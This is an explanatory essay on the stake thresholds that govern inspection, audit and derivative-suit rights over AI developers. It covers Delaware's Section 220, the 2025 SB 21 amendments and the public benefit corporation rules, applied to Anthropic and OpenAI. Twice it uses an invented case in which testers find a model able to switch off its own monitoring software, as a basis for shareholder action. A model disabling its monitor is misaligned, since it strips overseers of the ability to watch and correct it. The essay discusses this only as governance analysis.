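# Minimum-stake thresholds for audit and information rights over AI developers

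## Information rights, audits and the tests for holding them

An information right is a legal or contractual entitlement to receive or inspect a company's internal records, which are otherwise private. Some rules also let an outsider bring in an external auditor, someone from outside the company who checks its claims or conduct against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Many of these rights belong only to people with a large enough stake. The stake is usually a shareholding, but it can also be the share of the company's computing power ("compute") that a supplier provides or the amount a customer spends. The minimum stake a person must have to claim the right is called a claimant threshold.

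Developers of advanced AI keep most of what outsiders would like to know private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers share non-public material, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. No AI-specific law appears to give anyone a right to audit a developer based on the size of their stake. Existing stake-based rights come from contracts and from general company law, which applies to AI developers much as it does to other companies.

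### Five powers

"Audit rights" is a loose phrase, and people use it for at least five powers that give their holders quite different things.

The oldest information right is the right to inspect records, which lets a shareholder ask for minutes, accounts or other documents the company already has. According to H2O's *Information Access* (2025), a chapter of an open law casebook, stockholders had this right at common law before general incorporation statutes existed, and legislators narrowed it in early 2025. If a developer never tested a model for some dangerous capability, there is no result to read, and the right does not oblige anyone to run the test.

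In a derivative suit, a shareholder seeks a remedy on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. Documents may come out, but the shareholder first has to persuade a judge to let the case proceed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the main obstacle, the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

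A shareholder can also put a proposal to a vote, such as a resolution asking the board to publish a report on safety testing. This lets the shareholder make a case to the other shareholders but does not provide access to any documents. If the resolution is only advisory, the board might not have to follow it even if a majority votes in favor.

German and Dutch law both let a minority of shareholders seek the appointment of an auditor to investigate a company. What an AI audit would involve is still partly at the proposal stage. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of compute and governance records, and to interview staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, from one where the auditor relies largely on the company's word to one where the auditor could rule out material deception. They consider the lowest level the best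 that current practice achieves and the top two not yet feasible.

Testing a model measures how it behaves under chosen conditions. Anyone can do some testing on a public product, but deeper testing needs the developer's cooperation. The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 obtained that cooperation without owning a stake. Test results reveal little about how a company makes decisions or guards its systems. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one component as the whole, since a model that a company uses only internally can cause harm.

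Using one of these powers can help a shareholder use another. For example, records that a shareholder inspects may supply the grounds for a suit. But holding one power does not confer the others, so a shareholder who can sue the directors does not necessarily have the right to send in an auditor.

### Who owns and supplies the developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share. Citing the prospectus, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% of the company at listing and Google held 13.4%. All of that stock is non-voting. The seven co-founders keep control through a single special-class share, which a company they organised holds for them. Anthropic also rents capacity from Amazon and Google, and has committed to spend at least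 about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses that capacity. Both companies sell their own AI models in competition with Claude.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is not publicly listed, but International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%* describes preparations for a possible listing in 2027. Microsoft provides much of its computing power and owned 24% of it in September 2026, down from about 27% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI has promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. It is also developing the Stargate data centres with Oracle and SoftBank. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial business. It received a 26% stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to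 Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit.

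xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company. SpaceX is a compute supplier in its own right. SiliconANGLE (2026) found in its listing documents that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to its AI supercomputers, or $15 billion a year, even though the two companies' models compete.

### Why rules set a threshold, and whom it shuts out

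Answering a request costs money because staff have to find the documents, and lawyers have to read them and black out what the company may withhold. A shareholder with a tiny holding imposes that cost almost entirely on others. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares make up 14.6% of Anthropic, so the company has roughly 13.3 billion shares. If one request cost Anthropic $1 million to answer, the owner of a single share would bear less than a hundredth of a cent, while the owner of 1% would bear $10,000. A threshold is a crude way to make sure that whoever asks feels some of the expense, and it keeps out people who ask only to be a nuisance.

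The other common justification for a minimum stake is protecting secrets. In an H2O exercise for students, the chief executive of a motorcycle company's competitor owns one share in the company. Just before the annual meeting, he asks for all the board's records on corporate strategy, saying he needs them to cast an informed vote. A minimum stake would stop him only until he bought enough shares to meet it.

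A minimum-stake threshold would do almost nothing to protect an AI developer's secrets from a rich rival. Amazon and Google are such rivals to Anthropic, and they are the outside shareholders best placed to clear any percentage that it or a legislature might set. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may gain insight into its operations that could inform their competing efforts. A rule about the purpose of the request or a confidentiality agreement protects a secret from a large shareholder, and the size of the holding is close to irrelevant.

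A minimum-stake threshold excludes people who have no stake in the developer, even if its technology harms them. Someone whom a fraudster cheats with an AI-generated voice has no shares in the developer, buys no compute and may never have been its customer. PBC status gives such a person limited protection. The directors must weigh the interests of the people their company affects, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that those people have no right to sue if the directors fail to do so. Shareholders can sue, though courts defer to directors' decisions.

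Much then depends on whether large holders will protect everyone else's interests as well as their own. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter doubts that they will. It focuses on "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold equity and also provide something the company cannot do without. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft assured them of jobs, and Altman was back within days. The chapter interprets this as profit-minded stakeholders overpowering a board with a safety mission, though it acknowledges that its account of the causes is speculative. Microsoft had leverage because it supplied the servers, and it needed no formal information or audit rights.

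Brundage and colleagues give a reason for more optimism. Investors in AI face uncertain liability and cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so they also have a use for credible audits. This is probably right for dangers that would hurt the company through lawsuits, lost customers or a lower share price. But it gives investors no reason to look for harm that falls on strangers without affecting the company, so strangers would want their own right to investigate that harm.

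Abolishing thresholds would not solve the problem either, because many details of safety and security are legitimately confidential and a lay reader could understand little of them. An independent expert who reviews the material on everyone's behalf is therefore appealing, but which companies should have to admit one is a separate question.

### Thresholds on the developer

A developer threshold is a minimum size, measured by, for example, revenue or training compute, above which a developer must accept a duty such as an audit. A claimant threshold determines who may invoke a right against a company that is already subject to it. Legislators can use either threshold without the other.

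A developer's size can be measured by the capability of its systems. For their proposed audits, Brundage and colleagues single out companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best in the world on a broad set of benchmarks. They prefer this measure to compute or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk.

As a developer grows, it crosses more developer thresholds and owes more duties, but a claimant threshold set as a percentage of its shares becomes more expensive to meet, so fewer people can hold it to account. A developer threshold also applies whether or not anyone asks, whereas a claimant threshold leads to an audit only if someone qualifies and cares enough to demand one, which makes coverage patchy. Brundage and colleagues warn that when coverage is patchy, the developers who submit to audits bear the cost while the public remains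 exposed to those who do not.

### The parts of a test and the cost of passing it

A claimant threshold can be a percentage test, which sets a minimum fraction of the company's shares, or a fixed-amount test, which sets a minimum sum of money or nominal capital. Either may permit aggregation, which lets several holders combine their stakes to meet the minimum. Many rules add a holding period, which is how long the claimant must already have owned the stake. Some also include a test of the claimant's purpose.

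Anthropic combines a percentage test with aggregation and a holding period. The company created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect directors with its mission in mind. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, groups of stockholders that have held "a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient period of time" can sue trustees who neglect that mission. The advisers' description omits the figures, and the trust agreement was not public when the chapter appeared. Meeting the test gives stockholders only a right to sue, and the chapter expresses doubt that they would ever use it against trustees who permitted something unsafe but profitable.

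The money needed to pass a test is easy to write down. Let p be the percentage, V the company's value and A the fixed amount. A pure percentage test, such as the 3% test available to SpaceX under Texas law, costs p × V. A pure fixed-amount test costs A. Where a claimant may satisfy whichever is lower, the cost is

min(p × V, A).

Take an invented company whose rule requires 1% of the shares or $20 million worth of them, whichever is less.

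| Company's value | 1% of the shares | Fixed amount | Cost of qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $20 million | $20 million |

If a rule requires a stake of 1% or $20 million, whichever is lower, the cost of qualifying only doubles, from $10 million to $20 million, as the company's value rises from $1 billion to $1 trillion. With the percentage alone, it would rise to $10 billion. The percentage sets the cost until the company's value reaches V = A/p, where A is the fixed amount and p is the percentage, and the fixed amount sets it after that. Here, V is $2 billion. If the rule instead required 1% *and* $20 million, the claimant would need the higher of the two, which is 500 times as much at a company value of $1 trillion.

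V is less definite than it looks in the formula. Lichtenberg gives Anthropic's valuation at listing as $1.5 trillion, but 13.3 billion shares at $83 come to about $1.1 trillion. The difference presumably reflects convertible notes, share awards and other stock that Anthropic has yet to issue. One per cent of the company is therefore $15 billion or $11 billion, depending on what the rule counts. A rule that counted only voting shares would exclude Amazon's and Google's present holdings.

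Combining stakes to meet a threshold reduces the amount each investor needs to hold, but not the total. An organiser could reach $10 billion by recruiting ten institutions with $1 billion each, but recruiting a million people with $10,000 each is not realistic.

Claimants can recover the money spent on a minimum stake by selling the stock, but until then it is tied up. If funds cost 5% a year, holding $20 million of stock for a year costs $1 million, and holding $10 billion costs $500 million, not counting any fall in the share price. If the rules also require a holding period, someone who buys stock because of an alarming incident must wait before using the right, and by then the developer may have replaced the model involved.

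All of this assumes that there are shares to buy. While OpenAI remains unlisted, an outsider with $20 million may find no willing seller. Anthropic's stock is on the open market, so under a one-share rule an outsider could qualify for $83 at the offer price. The purpose test would then be nearly the only way to screen claimants.

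## Delaware's inspection right: one share and a proper purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, as are two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). In June 2026, some investors who file shareholder proposals were urging both companies to stay there when they went public, instead of following SpaceX to Texas. If the companies stay, their shareholders will keep their rights under Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which lets any stockholder inspect certain company records for a "proper purpose". The right first appeared in the statute in 1967, according to Finkel's *The Basics on Books and Records and SB 21*.

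Any stockholder may use Section 220, however few shares they own and however recently they bought them, as Fox Rothschild's *Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL)* explains. That guide cites the text from before the 2025 amendment, but the amended version, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full, still says "any stockholder" and adds no minimum. The section also does not require voting stock, so Amazon and Google qualify at Anthropic. Someone who buys a share the day after an alarming incident can ask for records at once, but a shareholder who then wants to bring a derivative suit must generally have owned stock when the wrong occurred.

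### From the demand to the court

The shareholder starts by sending a written demand, made under oath, to the company's registered office in Delaware or its principal place of business. People who hold shares through a broker count as stockholders, but they must enclose proof of ownership and swear that it is a true copy. A lawyer who makes the demand must attach a power of attorney.

Shareholders can lose on these formalities. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* recounts the case of FloSports, whose shareholders complained that it had stopped holding shareholder meetings and sharing financial information. The company rejected their three demands on procedural grounds, the trial court agreed, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

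The demand must also describe the purpose and the records sought with "reasonable particularity", and the records must be "specifically related" to the purpose. The company has five business days to reply. If it refuses or doesn't reply, the shareholder can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court. The company has to prove that the purpose is improper if the shareholder wants the list of stockholders, but the shareholder has to prove that it is proper for minutes and other internal records.

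A company can dispute whether the claimant is a stockholder. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Siyuan Ma v. iShopShops, Inc* (2026), the company objected that Ma was not a stockholder on the day she filed her complaint.

### Proper purposes and credible suspicions

A proper purpose is one "reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder". The two most common are valuing one's shares and investigating mismanagement. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) gives examples of improper purposes: mere curiosity, a fishing expedition, disagreement with a board decision, and harassing the company into buying the shareholder out.

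The courts tolerate some mixture of motives. In *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project, Inc* (Hume, 2025), an investor had put $1.5 million into a small software company and had been asking for its accounts since 2020. The company argued that he really wanted to force it to buy back his shares. Hume, a magistrate of the Court of Chancery, held that a secondary improper purpose does not defeat a demand, and that the company had to show the investor's *primary* purpose was improper. The investor did want a buyout, but only after years of trying to find out what his stock was worth. Hume accepted the valuation purpose but rejected a separate purpose of investigating wrongdoing.

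Valuing shares is a natural purpose for an inspection at a private company, where shareholders do not get the regular disclosures that a listed company must make. It is a weaker reason for a holder of Anthropic stock, who can look up the price. Shareholders asking about safety at a listed developer would probably have to say they are investigating wrongdoing, which requires evidence.

A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a "credible basis" to suspect it. In a case filed before the 2025 amendments, the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that the shareholder must show, on the balance of probabilities, a credible basis to suspect a *possibility* of wrongdoing. The shareholder need not show that wrongdoing probably happened. The court called this a "low bar" and held that the shareholder had cleared it, but still refused to order any further documents. The law firm Morris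 James notes that, under a 2020 ruling on the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, a shareholder may investigate wrongdoing without first showing a potentially viable claim against the board.

Outsiders seldom have internal documents when they demand inspection, so it matters whether they can use press reports as evidence. In March 2026 a divided Delaware Supreme Court decided that they can. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) describes the case, in which a minority stockholder of Paramount relied on reports that Paramount's controller had blocked a sale of the company so she could sell her own interest first. The court accepted "sufficiently reliable hearsay" and held that evidence that emerges after the demand can also count in exceptional circumstances. Prickett Jones, the firm that acted for the stockholder, says Paramount had objected to news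 reports with confidential sources.

The Paramount demand predated the amendments, but the ruling should still help shareholders who make demands now, because the amended statute also contains the words "first establish." Paramount had argued that these words required a stockholder to establish a proper purpose using what was known when the demand was sent. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the court took them to mean what the stockholder must prove before a judge orders inspection, which happens after the demand.

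### The closed list

The amendments came in a bill, SB 21, which the governor signed on 25 March 2025. According to Mayer Brown (2025), they apply to demands made after 17 February 2025. Before the amendments, the statute did not define "books and records". Courts usually ordered formal documents such as minutes, but sometimes ordered more. In a 2019 case against Palantir, a data-analysis company, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed inspection of emails, and Goodwin cites the case as one in which directors' and officers' text messages were also open to inspection.

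SB 21 replaced the open phrase with nine kinds of record:

- the certificate of incorporation
- the bylaws
- minutes of stockholder meetings and written stockholder consents, for the past three years
- communications to stockholders generally, for the past three years
- minutes of the board and its committees, and records of their actions
- materials given to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken" by it
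- annual financial statements, for the past three years
- agreements that give particular stockholders certain powers over the company
- questionnaires about directors' and officers' independence

Stockholders can also still ask for the stock ledger and the list of stockholders. A court may order anything else only if one of two exceptions applies.

If the company has no minutes, stockholder consents or annual accounts, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent". The same applies to a listed company that has no director questionnaires. This exception is for companies that keep poor records and does not affect a company with complete minutes.

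The other exception covers any "specific records", but the shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the records are "necessary and essential" to the purpose. This exception was not in the first draft of the bill, and legislators added it at the state bar association's suggestion, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025).

Shareholders' loss is easy to exaggerate. Morris James (2026) points out that informal material such as email was the exception under the old case law too. In a dispute over The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, a magistrate applying the old law allowed inspection of formal board documents only. The main thing shareholders lost was the chance to persuade a judge, under a lighter burden of proof, that their case was an exception.

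Shareholders also have less freedom with what they receive. The company may impose reasonable confidentiality terms and redact passages that are not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose. It may also require any later complaint about the same subject to incorporate everything it produced, which makes it harder to build a case on one damning sentence taken out of context.

### The first rulings on the new text

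Two magistrates issued detailed reports on the amended section on 22 December 2025. Wright (2025) wrote the longer one, in *Moran v. Unation, Inc.* Robert Moran had been chief executive of Unation, an events-listing company, and was its largest outside stockholder. He alleged that its chairman had kept even him from seeing the accounts. Unation refused his demand and then failed to defend the lawsuit.

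Wright had to interpret several phrases the legislature had left undefined, and he mostly chose the milder reading. He found that "reasonable particularity" is not a high threshold, since a demand passes if the company can understand why the shareholder is asking and what to look for. A "functional equivalent" is a document from which a reasonable reader would learn substantially the same things. He read the "compelling need" exception to require that a record be pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and that the information be unavailable elsewhere. He doubted that this added anything to the separate requirement that the record be "necessary and essential".

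Wright's reading of "specific records" may matter most to outsiders. A stricter reading would have required the shareholder to identify each document by details such as its author, date and subject line, which people outside a company can rarely do. He rejected it because shareholders would then need extensive discovery (court-ordered disclosure of evidence) to find out what to ask for. The demand letter also doesn't have to prove a compelling need, which the shareholder can try to prove later through discovery and trial.

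Moran got nearly everything he asked for, including tax returns and the documents supporting the company's valuations. But nobody argued the other side, and Wright had to treat the facts in the complaint as true. A company with good lawyers would have contested most of them.

*Trematerra* is better evidence on that point because the company fought the case at trial. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) reports that Hume used the "compelling need" exception to order valuation documents beyond the nine listed kinds. Like Wright, he borrowed the test from the law on when a litigant may see an opposing lawyer's private working papers. So stockholders can use the exception, at least to value shares in a private company that publishes no accounts.

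Dayforce, a payroll-software company, gave its shareholders some records in a dispute over its purchase by funds affiliated with the investment firm Thoma Bravo, but maintained that it owed them no more. The Delaware Court of Chancery granted part of their request for additional records and denied the rest.

The amendments look secure for now. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* reports that the court upheld SB 21's changes to the rules on conflicted transactions. The court did not address the changes to Section 220, which, as Wright noted, the challengers had not attacked.

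### One Anthropic share and a safety failure

In an invented example, a newspaper cites two unnamed employees in reporting that Anthropic released a new model even though its testers had found that the model could switch off the software monitoring it. A reader then buys one share and wants to know whether anyone told the board about the finding.

The holder would do better to say in the demand that the purpose is to investigate whether officers hid a known failure from the directors, or whether the directors heard of it and ignored it. "I am worried about this model" expresses only a citizen's concern, and "the board should not have released it" is only disagreement with a decision. The article might supply the credible basis if a judge found it reliable. The holder could add that, at a PBC, ignoring a danger to the public is itself mismanagement, though none of the rulings above settles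 whether that would help.

If the demand succeeds, the holder's access depends heavily on what reached the boardroom.

| Record | Available? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the board and its committees | Yes | On the list, though Anthropic could black out unrelated passages |
| Safety briefing the board used when it approved the release | Yes | Given to the board in connection with an action it took |
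| Safety briefing the board received but did nothing about | Doubtful | The list covers only materials connected with "actions taken" |
| Directors' emails about the failure | Probably not | Off the list, and minutes presumably exist, so the holder would have to prove a compelling need |
| Test results the board never saw | Probably not | Off the list, with the same burden of proof |
| Logs of the model's training | No, in practice | Off the list, and hard to call essential to a question about the board's knowledge |
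| Model weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned | No, in practice | They reveal nothing about what the directors knew |

If the directors read a warning and took no action, as in the third row, the statute's wording arguably excludes the warning itself from inspection, although the minutes may mention it. A court might treat a decision to do nothing as an action, but the statute does not specify this.

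The test results are the most serious loss for this holder. If employees found the failure and managers never passed it on, the results would be the best evidence that there was something to report. To get them, the holder would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that records nobody outside the company has seen are essential. Wright's reading helps a little, because the holder could ask for "the results of pre-release tests of the monitoring software" without naming a file. If the minutes didn't mention the failure, that would suggest either that nobody informed the board or that the secretary left the discussion out.

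The holder might have to keep what they learned private, because Anthropic could demand a confidentiality agreement and a court could enforce reasonable terms. The right is therefore more useful to someone preparing a lawsuit than to someone who wants to warn the public.

A director of Anthropic would be in a much better position than a shareholder to inspect its records. Section 220 lets directors examine "other corporate records" as well as the listed ones, for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company must prove that a purpose is improper. A director could plausibly ask for the test results and the training logs without owning any shares. Because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, it may be a better route to technical records than any shareholding.

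### Signing the right away

A private company can try to remove the inspection right by contract before anyone uses it. In *Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), a former consultant who had become a stockholder asked for records to value his equity and investigate possible mismanagement. The company argued, among other things, that he had waived his inspection rights in his stock option agreement.

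Section 220 does not expressly permit or forbid waivers, so parties can dispute whether a clause is clear enough to cover the statutory right and whether a court should enforce it against someone who had little chance to negotiate. Whatever the outcome would be, the prospect of litigating the clause may deter a small stockholder.

These waiver clauses matter most at unlisted developers such as OpenAI, where employees and early investors get their stock under agreements the company can write. Those employees and investors are also the shareholders most likely to have heard about a safety problem. An employee who holds only options has no inspection right to waive yet, because the statute covers stockholders and an option is only a right to buy stock. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq signs no agreement with the company, so a waiver in an employee's contract does not bind the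 buyer.

### Is a purpose test fairer than a stake test?

The case for a purpose test is that it addresses what companies worry about, which is a shareholder's motive for seeking records. Under Section 220, a company can contest the motive of a rival's chief executive however many shares he holds, and a court can limit what he sees and how he uses it. H2O cautions that it is unclear how courts will apply the 2025 changes alongside the older common-law right, so the company is not certain to defeat his request.

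A purpose test has its own bias, though. Unlike a stake test, which ignores the reason for a request, it favours people who can present their concern as a shareholder's concern. A pension fund worried about fraud can do this easily, while someone who bought a share because an AI model frightened them has to recast that fear as a question about directors' duties.

The more practical objection is that the cost of litigation works as a threshold that the statute does not mention. Delaware Litigation describes a familiar pattern in which the company resists, the shareholder sues, and the court sometimes grants the request after a trial. Neither Moran nor the investor in *Trematerra* was much like the owner of a single share. Moran had paid about $2.5 million for his first block of shares. The court aims to resolve these cases in 60 to 90 days, but he waited almost eight months from his formal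 demand to Wright's report, even though his opponent did not turn up. The investor in *Trematerra* went through two demands, two sets of lawyers and a trial with 55 exhibits.

It is possible to estimate how large this hidden threshold is for someone who cares only about money. Let C be the cost of the case, q the chance that it leads to an improvement at the company, and g the fraction by which that improvement would raise the share price. The case is worth bringing only if the value of the holding, h, satisfies

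h > C / (q × g).

If a case costs $100,000 and has an even chance of raising the share price by 1% (both invented assumptions), a shareholder's stake, h, must exceed $20 million for the expected gain to exceed the cost. A holder of one $83 share would spend about 1,200 times the share's value.

That is a serious barrier, but Section 220 still has two advantages over a percentage test. The formula does not include the company's value, so the hidden threshold need not rise as a developer grows. At the offer price, $20 million is less than 0.002% of Anthropic. Shareholders who are not seeking a financial return can also ignore the formula. A charity with one share and $100,000 for lawyers can bring a Section 220 case, but it could not afford anything close to a 1% stake.

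Some claimants manage without lawyers. The court papers list no counsel for the plaintiffs, Keesling and Ma, while both companies had law firms. A corporation must have a lawyer, so the court's registry rejected a response that Unation's chairman tried to file himself. A lay person who can obtain minutes without a lawyer would still struggle to prove a compelling need for anything more.

SB 21 probably made some records cheaper for a stockholder to get and others more expensive. Wright understood one aim of the amendments to be ending "trench warfare" over legitimate requests by encouraging companies to hand over the core board documents without a dispute. If they do, the owner of one share can get the minutes for little more than the cost of a properly sworn letter. Emails and unreported test results, which may be the records that matter for a question about AI safety, now cost more to pursue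 than they did before 2025.

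## Suing to enforce a public benefit: Anthropic, OpenAI and the $2 million test

Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can sue if they think the directors have neglected the public benefit, but this right doesn't entitle them to an audit. Section 220 lets the owner of one share inspect records such as board minutes, while suing requires a minimum stake. For Anthropic, that minimum fell from about $19.3 billion to $2 million when the company listed.

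Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, and each PBC must name its public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) "benefits all of humanity" (both charters quoted in CNA, 2026).

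### A duty to balance and a duty to report

Section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit, but it does not rank the three. A board could plausibly call its decision balanced whether it gave up revenue to test a model for another month or gave up some safety to release it on time.

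Under Section 366, the company must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include:

- the objectives the board has set
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- factual information, based on those standards, about whether the company met the objectives
- an assessment of its success

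Any stockholder has this information right automatically, without sending a demand letter or holding a minimum stake. But the board chooses the objectives and how to measure them, and the company assesses its own performance. An AI developer could set the objective of publishing a safety report with every model it releases, meet it each time, and never mention what its staff found in models it used only internally.

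A company's charter or bylaws may require it to issue statements more often, publish them, or obtain third-party certification, but the statute doesn't require any of these. According to CNA, no law requires an independent audit of whether a PBC is keeping to its mission. Some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices, but a company can be a PBC without it.

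### The minimum stake

Under Section 367, plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file suit. If the company has shares listed on a national securities exchange, they need only the lesser of 2% and shares with a market value of $2 million. The $2 million option does not exist at an unlisted company, although CNA describes the two tests as simple alternatives. Plaintiffs can meet either test "individually or collectively", so they can pool their holdings.

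The legislature has tightened the section since first passing it. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) preserves an older version, under which holders with the minimum stake "may maintain a derivative lawsuit". A smaller holder could have argued that this wording left other kinds of suit open. The current text applies the threshold to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing duty.

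But it applies only to that duty. Section 367's wording does not cover a suit to make a company send an overdue Section 366 statement, so the owner of a single share could arguably bring one.

Section 367 has no holding period of its own, but it preserves the ordinary conditions for derivative suits, including the rule that the plaintiff must generally have owned stock when the wrong occurred. Investors who first bought Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over something its directors did before they bought, even if they hold $2 million worth.

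### What it costs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion in its last private funding round, in May 2026, and 2% of that is $19.3 billion. When its public offering closed, the company confirmed the price of $83 a share and the listing on the Nasdaq, a national securities exchange. At that price, a stake of at least $2 million requires 24,097 shares.

The percentage test is now irrelevant at Anthropic. Section 367 counts outstanding shares, and 2% of those at listing is worth about $22 billion at the offer price, roughly 11,000 times the fixed amount of $2 million. The fixed amount is the lower threshold at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

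TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI has filed to go public but has not yet listed. Sam Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, only the 2% test applies. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion.

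| Company | Value | 2% of it | Minimum stake to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unlisted, May 2026 | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, listed, at $83 a share | about $1.1 trillion | about $22 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, unlisted, at its March 2026 valuation | $852 billion | about $17 billion | about $17 billion |
| OpenAI, if it listed at that value | $852 billion | about $17 billion | $2 million |

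Almost no one could meet a 2% test at companies this large. According to Business Today, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders kept a stake worth more than $18 billion after the offering, at $78 a share. At that price, 2% of the company would cost about $20.7 billion, so without the fixed $2 million threshold even a co-founder would probably have to join with another shareholder to sue. At OpenAI, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each hold far more than 2%, but neither is an obvious candidate to sue on the public's behalf, because the Foundation already controls the company and Microsoft sells it computing power.

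By contrast, ordinary people can reach $2 million by combining their holdings. A hundred Anthropic shareholders with $20,000 of stock each would qualify, as would one modest pension fund. Anthropic's suppliers also qualify, even though the stock they hold is non-voting.

A group that only just qualifies could fall below the threshold if the share price drops before it files, because the $2 million is measured on the filing date. If bad news about a model prompts the suit and also lowers the price by 10%, the group's 24,097 shares are worth about $1.8 million, and it needs another 2,677 before it can file. A higher price reduces the number of shares needed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, and at that price 22,495 were enough.

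### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

The stake only lets the plaintiffs sue. Under Section 365, directors have met their duty if their decision was informed, free of personal conflicts of interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Hardly any real decision about an AI model would fail the last test. In its listing documents, as CNA describes them, Anthropic tells investors that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering all three interests.

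Suppose testers found that an Anthropic model could switch off the software monitoring it. If the directors learned of this, discussed it and approved the release anyway, their decision was informed. The plaintiffs would lose unless they could show a conflict of interest, and under Section 365 owning the company's stock is not enough to create one. If nobody told the directors, the plaintiffs would have a better argument, because the board decided without knowing the most important fact. A suit is therefore more likely to succeed when directors failed to ask about a risk than when they knew about it and made a bad decision.

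It also rewards companies for documenting their decisions well. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A committee that reads the test results may well make better decisions, but its minutes would also be the company's best defence in a lawsuit, whatever the committee decided.

Plaintiffs who win might not receive any money. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith if there is no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. At a company with the usual clause, plaintiffs could expect at most an order requiring the directors to act differently.

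Even so, a $2 million holding gives plaintiffs little financial reason to sue. With the invented odds used for Section 220, an even chance of raising the share price by 1%, their expected gain is $10,000, and a suit over the balancing duty would probably cost many times that. If a suit benefits the company, a court can order the company to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees, which helps if the case is strong. But a suit that delayed a profitable model might lower the share price, reducing the value of the plaintiffs' own holdings.

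CNA reports that very few cases guide the application of PBC law, and that the online marketplace Etsy cited this uncertainty in 2017 as one reason for not becoming a PBC. Fewer than two dozen PBCs trade publicly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. In the one recent ruling CNA mentions, a Delaware judge held in 2026 that a PBC's board, unlike an ordinary board, need not get the highest reasonable price when it sells the company.

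OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on matters of safety and security. A stockholder who accused the board of putting profit ahead of safety could argue that this clause leaves the directors no interests to balance. If a judge agreed, the 2% threshold and the protection for balancing decisions might not apply, because the statute ties both to the balancing requirement. No court appears to have considered the argument.

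### Who controls the votes at Anthropic

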